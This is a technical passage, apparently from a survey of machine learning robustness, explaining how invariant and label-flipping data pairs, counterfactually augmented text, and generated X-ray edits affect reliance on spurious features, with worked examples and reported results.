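In this model, reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.8, 90% of pizza reviews are positive and 10% of sushi reviews are. The word "pizza" therefore strongly predicts a positive review, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive. These two sentences form an invariant pair. Reviewers elsewhere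 may prefer sushi, which would make α negative, so a classifier that relies on the dish will fail there.

A word can also affect a review's sentiment without being correlated with it. Suppose every review says that a dish "is" or "isn't" either "delicious" or "disappointing", and all four combinations are equally common. Half the reviews containing "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those containing "delicious", so neither word predicts the sentiment by itself. But changing either word reverses the sentiment, and a model that ignored "isn't" would be right only half the time.

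In natural language inference, the word "never" is associated with contradictions partly because of how crowdworkers wrote them, but adding it to a sentence often does change the correct answer, so two sentences that differ in this way are usually not an invariant pair. Matching distributions within each label suits this case better because it lets a model use "never" where the word changes the answer. A model that always gave the correct label would satisfy it perfectly. When Veitch and colleagues applied this penalty to the presence of negation words, worst-group accuracy rose substantially and average accuracy fell only slightly.

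Eisenstein argues that a meaningful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge. A correlation in the data cannot show whether a word is like "pizza" or like "isn't".

### Where deployment loss comes from

The transfer theorem requires exact invariance and fixed label frequencies, but Theorem 1 of GRIT requires neither. It applies to any linear model with weights w and, apart from some technical conditions, assumes only that the label distribution given the stable features is the same everywhere.

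Let p be the training distribution and q the deployment distribution. Write R_p(w) and R_q(w) for the model's expected logistic loss under each, z_S for the stable part of the features and z_U for the part in the spurious subspace. Bai and colleagues introduce an intermediate distribution m, which they call the bridge:

m(z_S, y, z_U) = p(z_S, y) · q(z_U | z_S, y).

The bridge has the stable features and labels of the training data but the spurious features of deployment. For birds, it amounts to keeping the training birds and giving them deployment backgrounds. Adding and subtracting the loss under the bridge gives

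R_q(w) = R_p(w) + [R_m(w) − R_p(w)] + [R_q(w) − R_m(w)].

We can bound the first bracket by matching each training example with a bridge example that has the same label and stable features. The two examples' features then differ only by a vector Δ in the spurious subspace, so the model's score changes by w·Δ. The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so the loss changes by at most |w·Δ|. The first bracket is therefore at most the average of |w·Δ|, and the matching that minimizes this average gives the tightest bound.

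The bridge and deployment distributions differ only in how common each value of the stable features is. The second bracket is at most its own absolute value, C(w) = |R_q(w) − R_m(w)|. Putting these together gives the theorem:

R_q(w) ≤ R_p(w) + C(w) + min E|w·Δ|.

Deployment loss is at most the sum of the training loss, the effect of a changed distribution of stable features, and the model's sensitivity to the spurious shift.

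Pairs can reduce the last term by helping to shrink w_U, the part of the weights that lies in the spurious subspace. If the average squared shift is at most ρ² in every spurious direction, this term is at most ρ‖w_U‖. The size of the shift, ρ, depends on deployment and may be unknown in advance, but a smaller w_U lowers the bound whatever ρ is.

In the two-feature bird example, shape has the same distribution in training and deployment, so C(w) = 0. The best matching changes the background of 90% of birds, and each change has size 2. For the ERM model, whose background weight is 2.94, the last term is 0.9 × 2 × 2.94 ≈ 5.30. Adding the training loss of 0.16 gives a bound of 5.46, well above the actual deployment loss of 2.16. The bound is loose because the slope of the loss is close to 1 only for examples that the model gets confidently wrong, and the ERM model classifies most birds correctly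 before their backgrounds change. For the shape model, the last term is zero, so the bound is 0.50, which equals its deployment loss.

### An invariant model that does worse in deployment

Pairs that vary only spurious features do not protect against the middle term, C(w). Suppose shape indicates the right type for 95% of birds close to the camera but only 60% of birds far away. These percentages are the same at every site, but 80% of the birds are close at the training site and only 20% at the deployment site.

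A model can ignore the background completely and give exactly the right probability for each bird. Its performance still falls:

| | Share of close birds | Accuracy | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% | 0.29 |
| Deployment | 20% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67% | 0.58 |

The whole increase in loss comes from C(w), because the deployment site has more birds that are hard to identify. No other model restricted to shape and distance could do better at either site. Bai and colleagues show more generally that one rule can be optimal in two environments and still have a different loss in each. A drop in accuracy after deployment is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on spurious features. Changing the backgrounds of some deployment pictures would be a better test.

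### The cost in training accuracy

In the two-feature bird example, ignoring the background raises the first term of the bound, R_p(w), from 0.16 to 0.50. Bai and colleagues give an example with a more extreme trade-off. A stable feature matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, while a spurious feature matches the label with probability 1 − ε in training and ε in deployment, for some ε below 1/4. The best model for the training data follows the spurious feature whenever the two features conflict.

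With ε = 1%, this model is right 99% of the time in training and 1% in deployment. Ignoring the spurious feature lowers training accuracy by 24 points and raises deployment accuracy by 74 points. As ε shrinks towards zero, the training loss of the model that uses both features approaches zero, while its deployment loss grows without limit. Selecting models on validation data from the training distribution would therefore favour this model more strongly as its deployment performance worsened.

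Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study cases where dropping a non-causal variable can reduce accuracy in deployment too, because the variable acts as a proxy for an unobserved cause of the outcome. In their linear example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + ε_Y and X = C₁ − C₂ + ε_X,

where C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model can observe C₂ and X but not C₁. For example, Y might be a health outcome, C₁ an unmeasured condition of the patient and X a laboratory reading that partly reflects it.

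X does not influence Y, so two readings from the same patient on different equipment would satisfy the non-ancestor condition. Requiring equal predictions for them would set the weight on X to zero. The best predictor is then simply C₂, with a mean squared error of 2. With X included, the best predictor is 1.5·C₂ + 0.5·X, with an error of 1.5. If both predictors are fitted to unlimited data from this model, later changes affect them as follows:

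| Change in deployment | Error using C₂ alone | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| readings of X rise by 2, with C₁ unchanged | 2 | 2.5 |
| X gains extra noise with variance 16 | 2 | 5.5 |

When C₁ changes, ignoring X more than doubles the error. In that case, GRIT's assumption does not hold for C₂ alone, because the distribution of Y given C₂ has changed.

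Zuo and Wang propose using unlabelled deployment data to decide whether to keep the proxy. This can work for the extra noise, which raises the variance of X from 3 to 19, but not for the two shifts in the mean. Both shifts raise the average of X by 2 and leave the joint distribution of C₂ and X otherwise unchanged, but one makes X worth keeping and the other makes it worth dropping. To choose correctly, someone would need a few labelled outcomes, or would need to know whether the patients or the equipment had changed.

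## Pairs that flip the label

A label-flipping pair, such as the gull and the sparrow over the same forest, changes a feature that the model should use, unlike an invariant pair, which changes one that it should ignore. Any feature that the editor leaves unchanged in a label-flipping pair appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts the label by itself.

### How a flip makes the background uninformative

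In the two-feature bird model, suppose an editor copies every training picture and replaces the bird with one of the other type. The new bird's shape agrees with the new label 80% of the time, as before. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, which makes 50% overall. ERM on the combined data therefore gives

w_s = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 and w_b = ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.

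These are the weights that a single invariant pair produced, but here nobody had to notice that the background was a problem.

The edited copies affect the model through the average loss, rather than by imposing an equation as the invariant pair did, so their effect depends on how many there are. With 1,707 edited pictures added to 19,000 originals, the background still agrees with the label 87.6% of the time. The weight on the background falls only from 2.94 to 1.95 and remains larger than the weight on shape.

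An unedited word can still affect the label in combination with other words, as "isn't" does before "delicious" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. If editors flip the sentiment by changing only the adjective, "isn't" occurs equally often with both labels. A model that can combine words may still learn that "isn't" reverses the adjective, but a linear model that adds up a score for each word cannot.

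### The first edited datasets

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The originals and their edits together are called counterfactually augmented data. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one edit of each.

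In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative rating and "romantic" a positive one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so both lost their predictive value in the combined data. The table gives the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier based on word frequencies, and of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test reviews | SVM, edited test reviews | BERT, original test reviews | BERT, edited test reviews |
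|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The SVM gained less accuracy on edited reviews when edits were a small part of the training data, as in the bird calculation. The edited test reviews came from the same editing process as the training edits, so accuracy on other kinds of text is stronger evidence of robustness. Training BERT on the half-edited set instead of the same number of original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

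Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs for natural language inference, each consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. A network given only the hypotheses labeled 69% of the original test pairs correctly, about twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The same network did no better than guessing when trained only on edited pairs, in which one hypothesis could appear with different labels.

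Workers spent about five minutes on each review, which led others to automate the edits. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced words that seemed to determine the sentiment with their antonyms. Their program changes "boring" to "interesting" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" but leaves "free", which had predicted negative reviews. The resulting classifiers were 12 to 25 points more accurate on human-edited test reviews than classifiers trained on the originals.

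### Testing whether the edited words are the stable ones

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a linear model to explain why a classifier would rely on a word like "horror". A hidden common cause influences two features, x₁ and x₂, but only x₁ influences the label. If all the coefficients and noise variances are 1, linear regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If x₁ is observed with measurement error, also of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because x₂ helps to estimate the true x₁. They argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect to measurement error.

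This suggested a test that replaces words in the training data with random ones. If the words that editors change correspond to x₁, replacing them should make a model rely more on x₂ and hurt its performance most on unfamiliar text. Replacing the unedited words should hurt performance on unfamiliar text less, and might even improve it.

The SVM's results fitted this prediction. Replacing all the edited words lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing the unedited words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. Words that automatic methods picked out as important to a classifier did not show this pattern.

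For BERT, replacing the edited words lowered Yelp accuracy by 31.4 points, and replacing the unedited words lowered it by 13.6 points. The unedited words therefore also contained information that was useful on a different site, so making all of those words uninformative lowers accuracy there.

### When the gains did not appear

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the inference edits with an equal amount of ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained successor to BERT, on 8,300 original and edited examples, 8,300 ordinary examples, or only the 1,700 originals. The first two models did about equally well on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied sources, and both did better than the third.

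One test appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation word without changing any correct answer. The model trained with edits did worse on this test than both other models, including the one trained on a fifth as many examples.

Minimal edits also repeat most of the original text. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Each edit adds a single contrast, without the new vocabulary and situations that a newly written example supplies. Huang and colleagues therefore see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data if they take as long to produce as new examples.

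### A linear model of complete and incomplete edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is that two children are eating. An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, so a simple model learns to ignore it.

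Their linear model has a label y of +1 or −1, with both equally common. The stable features x_r have mean yμ_r and the spurious features x_s have mean yμ_s, each with independent noise of variance 1. Both mean vectors have length 1. With unlimited original data, least squares gives the weights

ŵ = (μ_r/3, μ_s/3),

so the model relies on both kinds of feature equally. The robust model, which ignores x_s, has weights (μ_r/2, 0).

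A complete edit subtracts 2yμ_r from the stable features x_r, which changes their mean to that of the opposite label, and leaves the spurious features x_s unchanged. The spurious features have mean yμ_s in the originals and −y′μ_s in the edits, where y′ is the new label. In an equal mixture of originals and edits, these means cancel, so x_s has no correlation with the label or with x_r, and least squares recovers the robust model exactly.

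Now split the stable features into x₁, which editors change, and x₂, which they don't. The cancellation that removed x_s now removes x₂ as well, because nothing in the data distinguishes an unedited stable feature from a spurious one. Let r be the squared length of μ₁, the mean of the edited features. Since the whole of μ_r has length 1, r measures how much of the stable signal the edits cover. The weights become

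ŵ_inc = (μ₁/(1 + r), 0, 0).

The model ignores x₂ and gives x₁ more than its proper weight of μ₁/2.

Proposition 1 compares this model with one trained on originals alone. It measures error as the average squared difference from the robust model's score, on test data where x_s is pure noise. The model trained on originals has an error of 1/6. The proposition states that incomplete edits give a larger error whenever

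r < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

The published proof contains a slip that affects this number. One step sets the average product of x₁ and x₂ to zero, although both follow the label and so vary together. With the missing term restored, the error after incomplete edits is

(1 − r) / (2(1 + r)),

which exceeds 1/6 only when r is below 1/2.

| Share of stable signal edited, r | Error after incomplete edits | Error with originals alone |
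|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

Editing too few of the stable features can still be worse than editing nothing. The threshold also depends on the deployment data. If the spurious features reverse at test time instead of becoming noise, the error from training on the originals alone rises to 7/18, and incomplete edits are worse only when r is below 1/8. Even narrow edits can therefore be worthwhile when a severe reversal is likely.

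If edits make up a share p of the training data, each unedited feature keeps a fraction 1 − 2p of its original covariance with the label, which is 80% when p is 10% and zero when p is 50%. A smaller share of edits preserves more of this covariance for x₂, but also for x_s.

### Accuracy on edits of an unseen type

To test this explanation, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type. "Lexical" edits replace a few words without changing their parts of speech, "insert" edits only add words, and "resemantic" edits replace a short phrase. For each of these three types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and the 700 corresponding edits. They trained the baseline on a similar number of ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy on test pairs of each type, averaged over five runs, with the type used in training in bold.

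| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | **79.7%** | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insert edits | 67.8% | **79.3%** | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1% | 76.4% | **75.3%** | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical edits by 4.5 points and lowered it on all five other types. Training on insert edits lowered accuracy on four of the five other types. Resemantic edits transferred better, probably because replacing a phrase covers many of the changes that the other types make. The results on negation edits are the least certain, since that test set had only 80 examples.

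The harm depended on how much ordinary data the model also saw. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits, no model fell more than 1.5 points below the baseline on an unseen type. This agrees with the 1 − 2p calculation. *CREST* (2023), which generated edits of film reviews automatically, likewise found that adding edits equal to 4% of the dataset improved accuracy on every outside dataset. Accuracy began to fall when the proportion reached 85%, although it rose again when every review had an edit.

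When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types but kept the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. Collecting more edits of the usual kinds helped less. Edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit of edits. BERT scored 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

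The instruction to edit minimally may limit variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger changes while keeping the text similar to the original. For sentiment classification, training on these looser edits improved accuracy on both in-domain and out-of-domain data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

### Edits that create new spurious correlations

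Anything that editors habitually change along with the label becomes a predictor of the label. In the first counterfactual edits of inference examples, "no" was among the ten words that workers most often inserted when they turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Joshi and He found that contradiction was already the most common label among original examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, and that the edits increased its share.

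Models trained with the edits relied more on this cue. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis contained a negation word but was not a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with edits and 63.3% without. On the test that appends "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% with edits and 57.5% without, which matches what Huang and colleagues found.

The edits also strengthened a second correlation, between entailment and word overlap. Among examples where the premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, the edited data had a higher proportion of entailments than the original data. It is unclear whether this changed the models' behaviour, because models trained with and without the edits all scored below 10% on a test designed to expose reliance on overlap, leaving little room for a difference to show.

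### When the editor changes the wrong thing

An automatic editor may misidentify the part of the text that determines the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) studies this error with beer reviews that discuss several aspects of a beer. Suppose the label is the rating for smell, and the review reads "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." Taste is a spurious feature because beers that smell good usually taste good.

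Their editor first trains a network to select the sentence that best predicts the label. It then replaces that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label. Let α be the probability that it removes the taste sentence by mistake, and β the probability that the inserted sentence is about smell. After the edit, the original and its copy retain the following fractions of each aspect's link with the label:

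| Sentence removed | Sentence inserted | Smell's link retained | Taste's link retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| smell | smell | 1 | 0 |
| smell | taste | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| taste | smell | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| taste | taste | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over the cases gives ½ + (β − α)/2 for smell and ½ − (β − α)/2 for taste.

The third row is the basis for their argument that some errors help. The edited review might read "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." This is nonsense, but it does less damage than "This beer smells great. It tastes terrible", which would teach the model that taste determines the rating and smell does not. Suppose a good smell implies a positive label 90% of the time and a good taste 85% of the time, and the editor removes the wrong sentence in 27% of reviews. If the inserted sentence is always about smell, those figures become about 85% for smell and 55% for taste. The error helps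 only compared with the fourth row, since an editor that never removed the wrong sentence would do better still.

The wider gap makes it easier for a newly trained network to select the right sentence. Plyler and Chi therefore repeat the process, using each new network to edit the original reviews. They prove that, in a simplified model with enough data, the error rate falls to a low fixed point if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above that threshold, the process moves towards the spurious feature instead.

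For smell, the share of selected sentences that human annotators had marked as being about the right aspect rose from 56.0% before any editing to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at the end. For hotel location, it rose from 71.0% to 88.0%. For hotel cleanliness, it barely moved, from 55.8% to 56.0%, and the final figure varied widely between the three runs. These figures show that the networks attend to the right sentences more often, but they do not measure accuracy after a distribution shift.

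### Language models as editors

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) targeted phrases in the hypothesis that give away the label. For instance, all 1,784 training examples containing "nobody is" were contradictions. GPT-5 mini edited each premise to change the label but kept the hypothesis fixed, so the phrase appeared with both the original label and a new one. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it moved the boys' trampoline inside. Two language models then checked each edit, and the dataset included only the edits that both accepted.

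The experiment started from a small classifier already trained on ordinary data. Further training used 14,631 originals with suspect phrases, an edited version of each, and 29,262 ordinary examples that changed every epoch. Consistency is the share of pairs in which a model labels both members correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on original data | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 89.4% | 63.5% |
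| Further training on pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Further training on pairs and ordinary data | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. However, the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the result does not show whether the model handles unfamiliar kinds of edits, where Joshi and He found the losses. The procedure could also strengthen the link between word overlap and entailment. In one edit, the hypothesis described a tall person, and the language model added "tall" to the premise so that the hypothesis would follow from it.

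The classifier in this experiment was small. *COFFEQA* (2026), a paper on training question-answering models with edited examples, notes that fine-tuning large language models on such examples has received limited attention.

### Edits that flip only a model's prediction

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) used edits that change a classifier's prediction without necessarily changing the correct label. They first trained an image classifier in the usual way. For each picture, they drew a target label at random and searched for a small change that would make the classifier predict it. The search also favoured changing few pixels and keeping the picture typical of the target class. They then trained a new classifier only on the altered pictures, using the target labels.

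These pairs do not strictly flip the label, because a person might still see a waterbird in a picture labelled "landbird". But the target labels are random, so they are uncorrelated with both the original bird and the background, and the new classifier can learn only from the alterations.

On Waterbirds, the new classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 76.1% on unaltered test pictures, compared with 65.0% for standard training. Average accuracy was 86.5%, one point lower. Altered pictures that weren't required to look typical gave worst-group accuracies between 56.6% and 63.0%, so that requirement seems to matter. Sadiku and colleagues report no such advantage over standard training on a second dataset, where big dogs usually appear outdoors and small dogs indoors.

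It is unclear why the method works on Waterbirds. The first classifier determines which edits count as evidence for a label, so if it relied entirely on backgrounds, the edits could consist of traces of water and land. One safeguard is to have someone check what changed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) combines such edits with feedback from a teacher, and reports better results than other correction methods on five datasets.

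### Requirements compared with invariant pairs

Both kinds of pair require the editor to change only what was intended, but unintended changes have opposite effects in the two kinds. Accidentally changing the bird's shape in an invariant pair discourages the model from using shape, while accidentally changing the background in a label-flipping pair encourages it to use the background. If the background changes along with the bird in 20% of the edited pictures, it agrees with the label in 23% of the edits and 59% of the combined data, and its weight is 0.36 instead of zero. The need to avoid unintended changes conflicts with the need to flip the label reliably. *iFlip* (2026), which refines edits over several rounds, found that edits that flip the label more often also tend to change more of the text.

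Invariant pairs must vary every spurious feature, because the model can still use any that they miss. Label-flipping pairs need to cover all the stable features instead, since the model may lose any that stay fixed. In UrbanCars, for example, invariant pairs have to vary both the background and the second object. A label-flipping pair that replaces an urban car with a country car makes both uninformative, even if nobody has identified them as spurious. Label-flipping pairs therefore suit tasks where people can recognise what determines the label but cannot list everything that might be correlated with it.

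Both members of a label-flipping pair need correct labels, whereas invariant pairs need none. When there are two classes, flipping every example also makes them equally common in training. The model's probabilities would therefore be wrong at a site with few waterbirds unless someone corrected them for the site's label frequencies.

Pairs that flip the label and pairs that keep it have different weaknesses, so they can complement each other. *SALAD* (2025) trains text classifiers with both, pulling a sentence's representation towards copies that keep its label and away from edits that flip it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does something similar for models that score the quality of answers. It adds pairs labelled as ties because edits that change quality may also change irrelevant features.

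## Where pairs come from and how they go wrong

Whoever makes an invariant pair has to know or assume that a certain difference should not affect the prediction, and then produce that difference without producing others. An unwanted change does the most harm when it affects only one member of the pair, because training teaches the model to ignore whatever differs between the two.

### How much someone has to know

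*From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which introduced NCM, distinguishes four levels of prior knowledge about spurious features.

| Level | What someone knows | How the knowledge enters training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | an exact mathematical description of what is irrelevant | as a constraint built into the model | a network for molecules with their symmetries built in |
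| 2 | which features are irrelevant, but no formula for them | by editing examples or collecting suitable pairs | X-rays with and without lines from medical equipment |
| 1 | only that the differences between two sources are irrelevant | by measuring the same specimens at both sources | one tissue sample under two microscopes |
| 0 | nothing | it cannot | none |

Pairs are useful at levels 1 and 2. Bai and colleagues compare them to class labels, since people can point to dogs without being able to define a dog, and can likewise supply two images that differ by a microscope's effect without being able to describe that effect.

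Their argument about level 0 uses the causal chain z₁ → y → z₂, in which z₁ is a cause of the label y and z₂ is an effect of it. Data from this chain have the distribution

P(z₁)·P(y | z₁)·P(z₂ | y) = P(y)·P(z₁ | y)·P(z₂ | y).

The right-hand side is symmetric in z₁ and z₂, so the reversed chain, with z₂ as the cause, fits the data equally well. The data therefore can't identify z₂ as the feature to avoid, and a model will favour z₂ if it predicts the label better or is easier to extract from the input. Data from several environments can distinguish the two chains, but only if we assume that the label depends on its causes in the same way in every environment, which is already a form of prior knowledge.

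### Measuring the same specimen twice

Repeated measurement needs only level 1 knowledge. If a laboratory images one slide under two microscopes, the pair contains the difference between the microscopes, even if the laboratory doesn't know whether that difference is in colour, sharpness or something nobody has thought of.

The typical error is that the specimen changes between measurements. Tissue on a slide changes little in an afternoon, but a patient's condition may change more. Chest X-rays, for example, have two common views. Staff usually take the PA view with the patient standing and often take the AP view with the patient lying down, and sicker patients are more likely to be lying down. If a hospital searches its archive for patients with both views, it may therefore find pairs in which the AP image shows a more advanced illness. A model trained to ignore the difference between the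 images would learn to ignore signs of the illness. Taking both images on the same day avoids this but exposes the patient to extra radiation and takes more staff time.

Repeated measurements also cover only the equipment used to take them. Pairs from two microscopes show how those two differ, but a third may shift the features in another direction.

### Compositing and simple transformations

Cutting an object out of one picture and pasting it onto another background needs level 2 knowledge, since the editor must decide that the background should change. The Waterbirds pairs are an example.

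Compositing leaves traces, such as a hard outline or light from the wrong direction. In Waterbirds both members of a pair are composites, so both have a pasted outline, and it largely cancels in the difference between them. Pairing an untouched photograph with a composite would be riskier, because only the composite would have the outline. But if the cut-out includes a thin rim of the original water, the rim stays in both pictures, and the pair does nothing to stop the model from using it.

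Mechanical transformations such as rotation are the easiest edits to make. Bai and colleagues paired handwritten digits with copies rotated by 45° and tested on digits rotated by 90°, an angle that no training image had. Accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 60.5% for ERM. The transformation has to preserve the label across the whole range used, which rotation does not always do, since turning a 6 by 180° makes it a 9.

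### Matching similar examples

When nobody can measure a specimen twice or edit it, a program can search existing data for similar examples to pair. Bai and colleagues compared this with random pairing and with constructed pairs, such as the Waterbirds composites. In each case they used a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. NCM finds the directions along which paired examples differ most and removes them from the features before fitting the classifier. The table includes PACS, a dataset of objects shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which had no constructed pairs.

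| Pairs used | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | ColoredMNIST, test accuracy | PACS, average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 78.1% | 9.3% | 93.7% |
| random | 26.9% | 17.6% | 65.3% |
| nearest neighbours | 52.1% | 64.9% | 95.3% |
| constructed | 81.2% | 69.3% | – |

On Waterbirds, constructed pairs beat ERM by 3.1 points, while nearest-neighbour pairs scored 26 points below ERM and random pairs 51 points below. Bad pairs can be worse than none because the method removes whatever differs within a pair. Two nearest neighbours may show different birds against similar backgrounds, in which case the method mostly removes information about the bird.

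In the two-feature bird model, random birds of the same type differ more in shape than in background. Removing the direction with the larger differences therefore removes shape and leaves the classifier with only the background. Its deployment loss is 2.85, compared with 2.16 for ERM, which gives shape some weight. Ignoring the birds' types when pairing them doesn't help, because shape and background then tend to change together, so the direction with the largest differences separates waterbirds from landbirds.

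Matching did much better on the other two datasets. Bai and colleagues explain the ColoredMNIST result by noting that digits vary less than birds, so two similar digits are closer to a true pair. ERM's accuracy on ColoredMNIST was also very low, which left little room for matching to do worse. On PACS, nearest neighbours beat ERM by 1.6 points, although the paper's discussion lists PACS among the datasets where matching fails.

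Tuning also accounts for some of the gap between random and constructed pairs. For the figures above, the researchers chose the number of removed directions using validation data that resembled the training data. When they used validation data from the test environment instead, random pairs reached 70.6% on ColoredMNIST, close to the 71.4% for constructed pairs. Someone preparing for an unknown deployment rarely has such data.

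Good pairs are not sufficient either. MatchDG, an earlier method that penalises differences between the representations of matched examples, had a worst-group accuracy of only 53.6% with the same constructed Waterbirds pairs.

### Editing X-rays with a generative model

Generative models can make edits that cutting and pasting cannot, such as showing how a patient's chest would have looked in the other view. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted a generator trained on one hospital's X-rays to a second dataset. To edit an image, their model first infers from the image and its recorded attributes a noise pattern that would have produced it. It then changes an attribute, here the view, and generates a new image from the same noise. Reusing the noise imitates the definition of a counterfactual, in which the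 noise stays fixed.

They tested whether such edits could correct a classifier for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected training images so that the X-ray view predicted effusion. Where this correlation was strongest, 81% of PA images showed effusion but only 0.6% of AP images did. They then added copies of images with the view changed and the diagnosis kept. For comparison, they tried duplicating images with the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and ordinary augmentation such as cropping and rotation. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with effusion above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

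| Training data | Predictions that change when the view is edited | AUC on real images | AUC on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| biased data only | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| with rare combinations duplicated | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| with ordinary augmentation | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| with view-edited copies | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

The edited copies made the classifier far less sensitive to edits of the view, but hardly changed its performance on real images. Duplicating rare cases gave slightly better performance on real images and a smaller gap in AUC between the two real views (0.030 compared with 0.071). Xing and colleagues used different versions of their generator to make the training copies and to test the classifier, so the classifier could not do well on the test just by learning one version's artifacts. The two versions belong to the same family, though, and may share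 some artifacts. The result is good evidence that training on edited copies makes a model treat edited images consistently, but only weak evidence that it improves diagnosis.

### Editing an image or generating a new one

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, asked whether editing existing images is better than generating new ones with chosen attributes. They sampled chest X-rays so that most men were healthy and most women had pleural effusion. They trained generators on this biased sample, then used the generators to add one synthetic image per real image, with the proportions reversed. They trained a classifier on the combined data and tested it on data without the induced correlation.

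They also varied what happens to the other recorded variables when one changes. The first option holds them all fixed, the second updates them according to statistical associations, and the third updates only those downstream of the changed variable in a causal graph. In that graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. The table shows AUC averaged over 21 combinations of bias and share of labelled images.

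| Synthetic images | Other variables fixed | Associations followed | Causal graph followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| newly sampled | 0.807 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| edited from real images | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.817 |

Every option improved on the average of 0.789 without synthetic images, but editing did not beat plain sampling on average. Editing tended to do better when most images had labels. With all labels available and 95% of men healthy and 95% of women ill, causal edits gave 0.843 and causal sampling 0.831. When only 1% of images had labels, edits gave 0.747 and samples 0.762. Ibrahim and colleagues found that edited images were more realistic but less varied, because each starts from a real image. On X-rays from a different dataset, causal edits were slightly ahead, at 0.897 compared with 0.892.

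These results come from using edited images as additional training examples, without telling the classifier which images were paired. Some were label-flipping edits, which changed the disease itself. A sampled image has no partner, so it cannot be used in a method that compares the two members of a pair.

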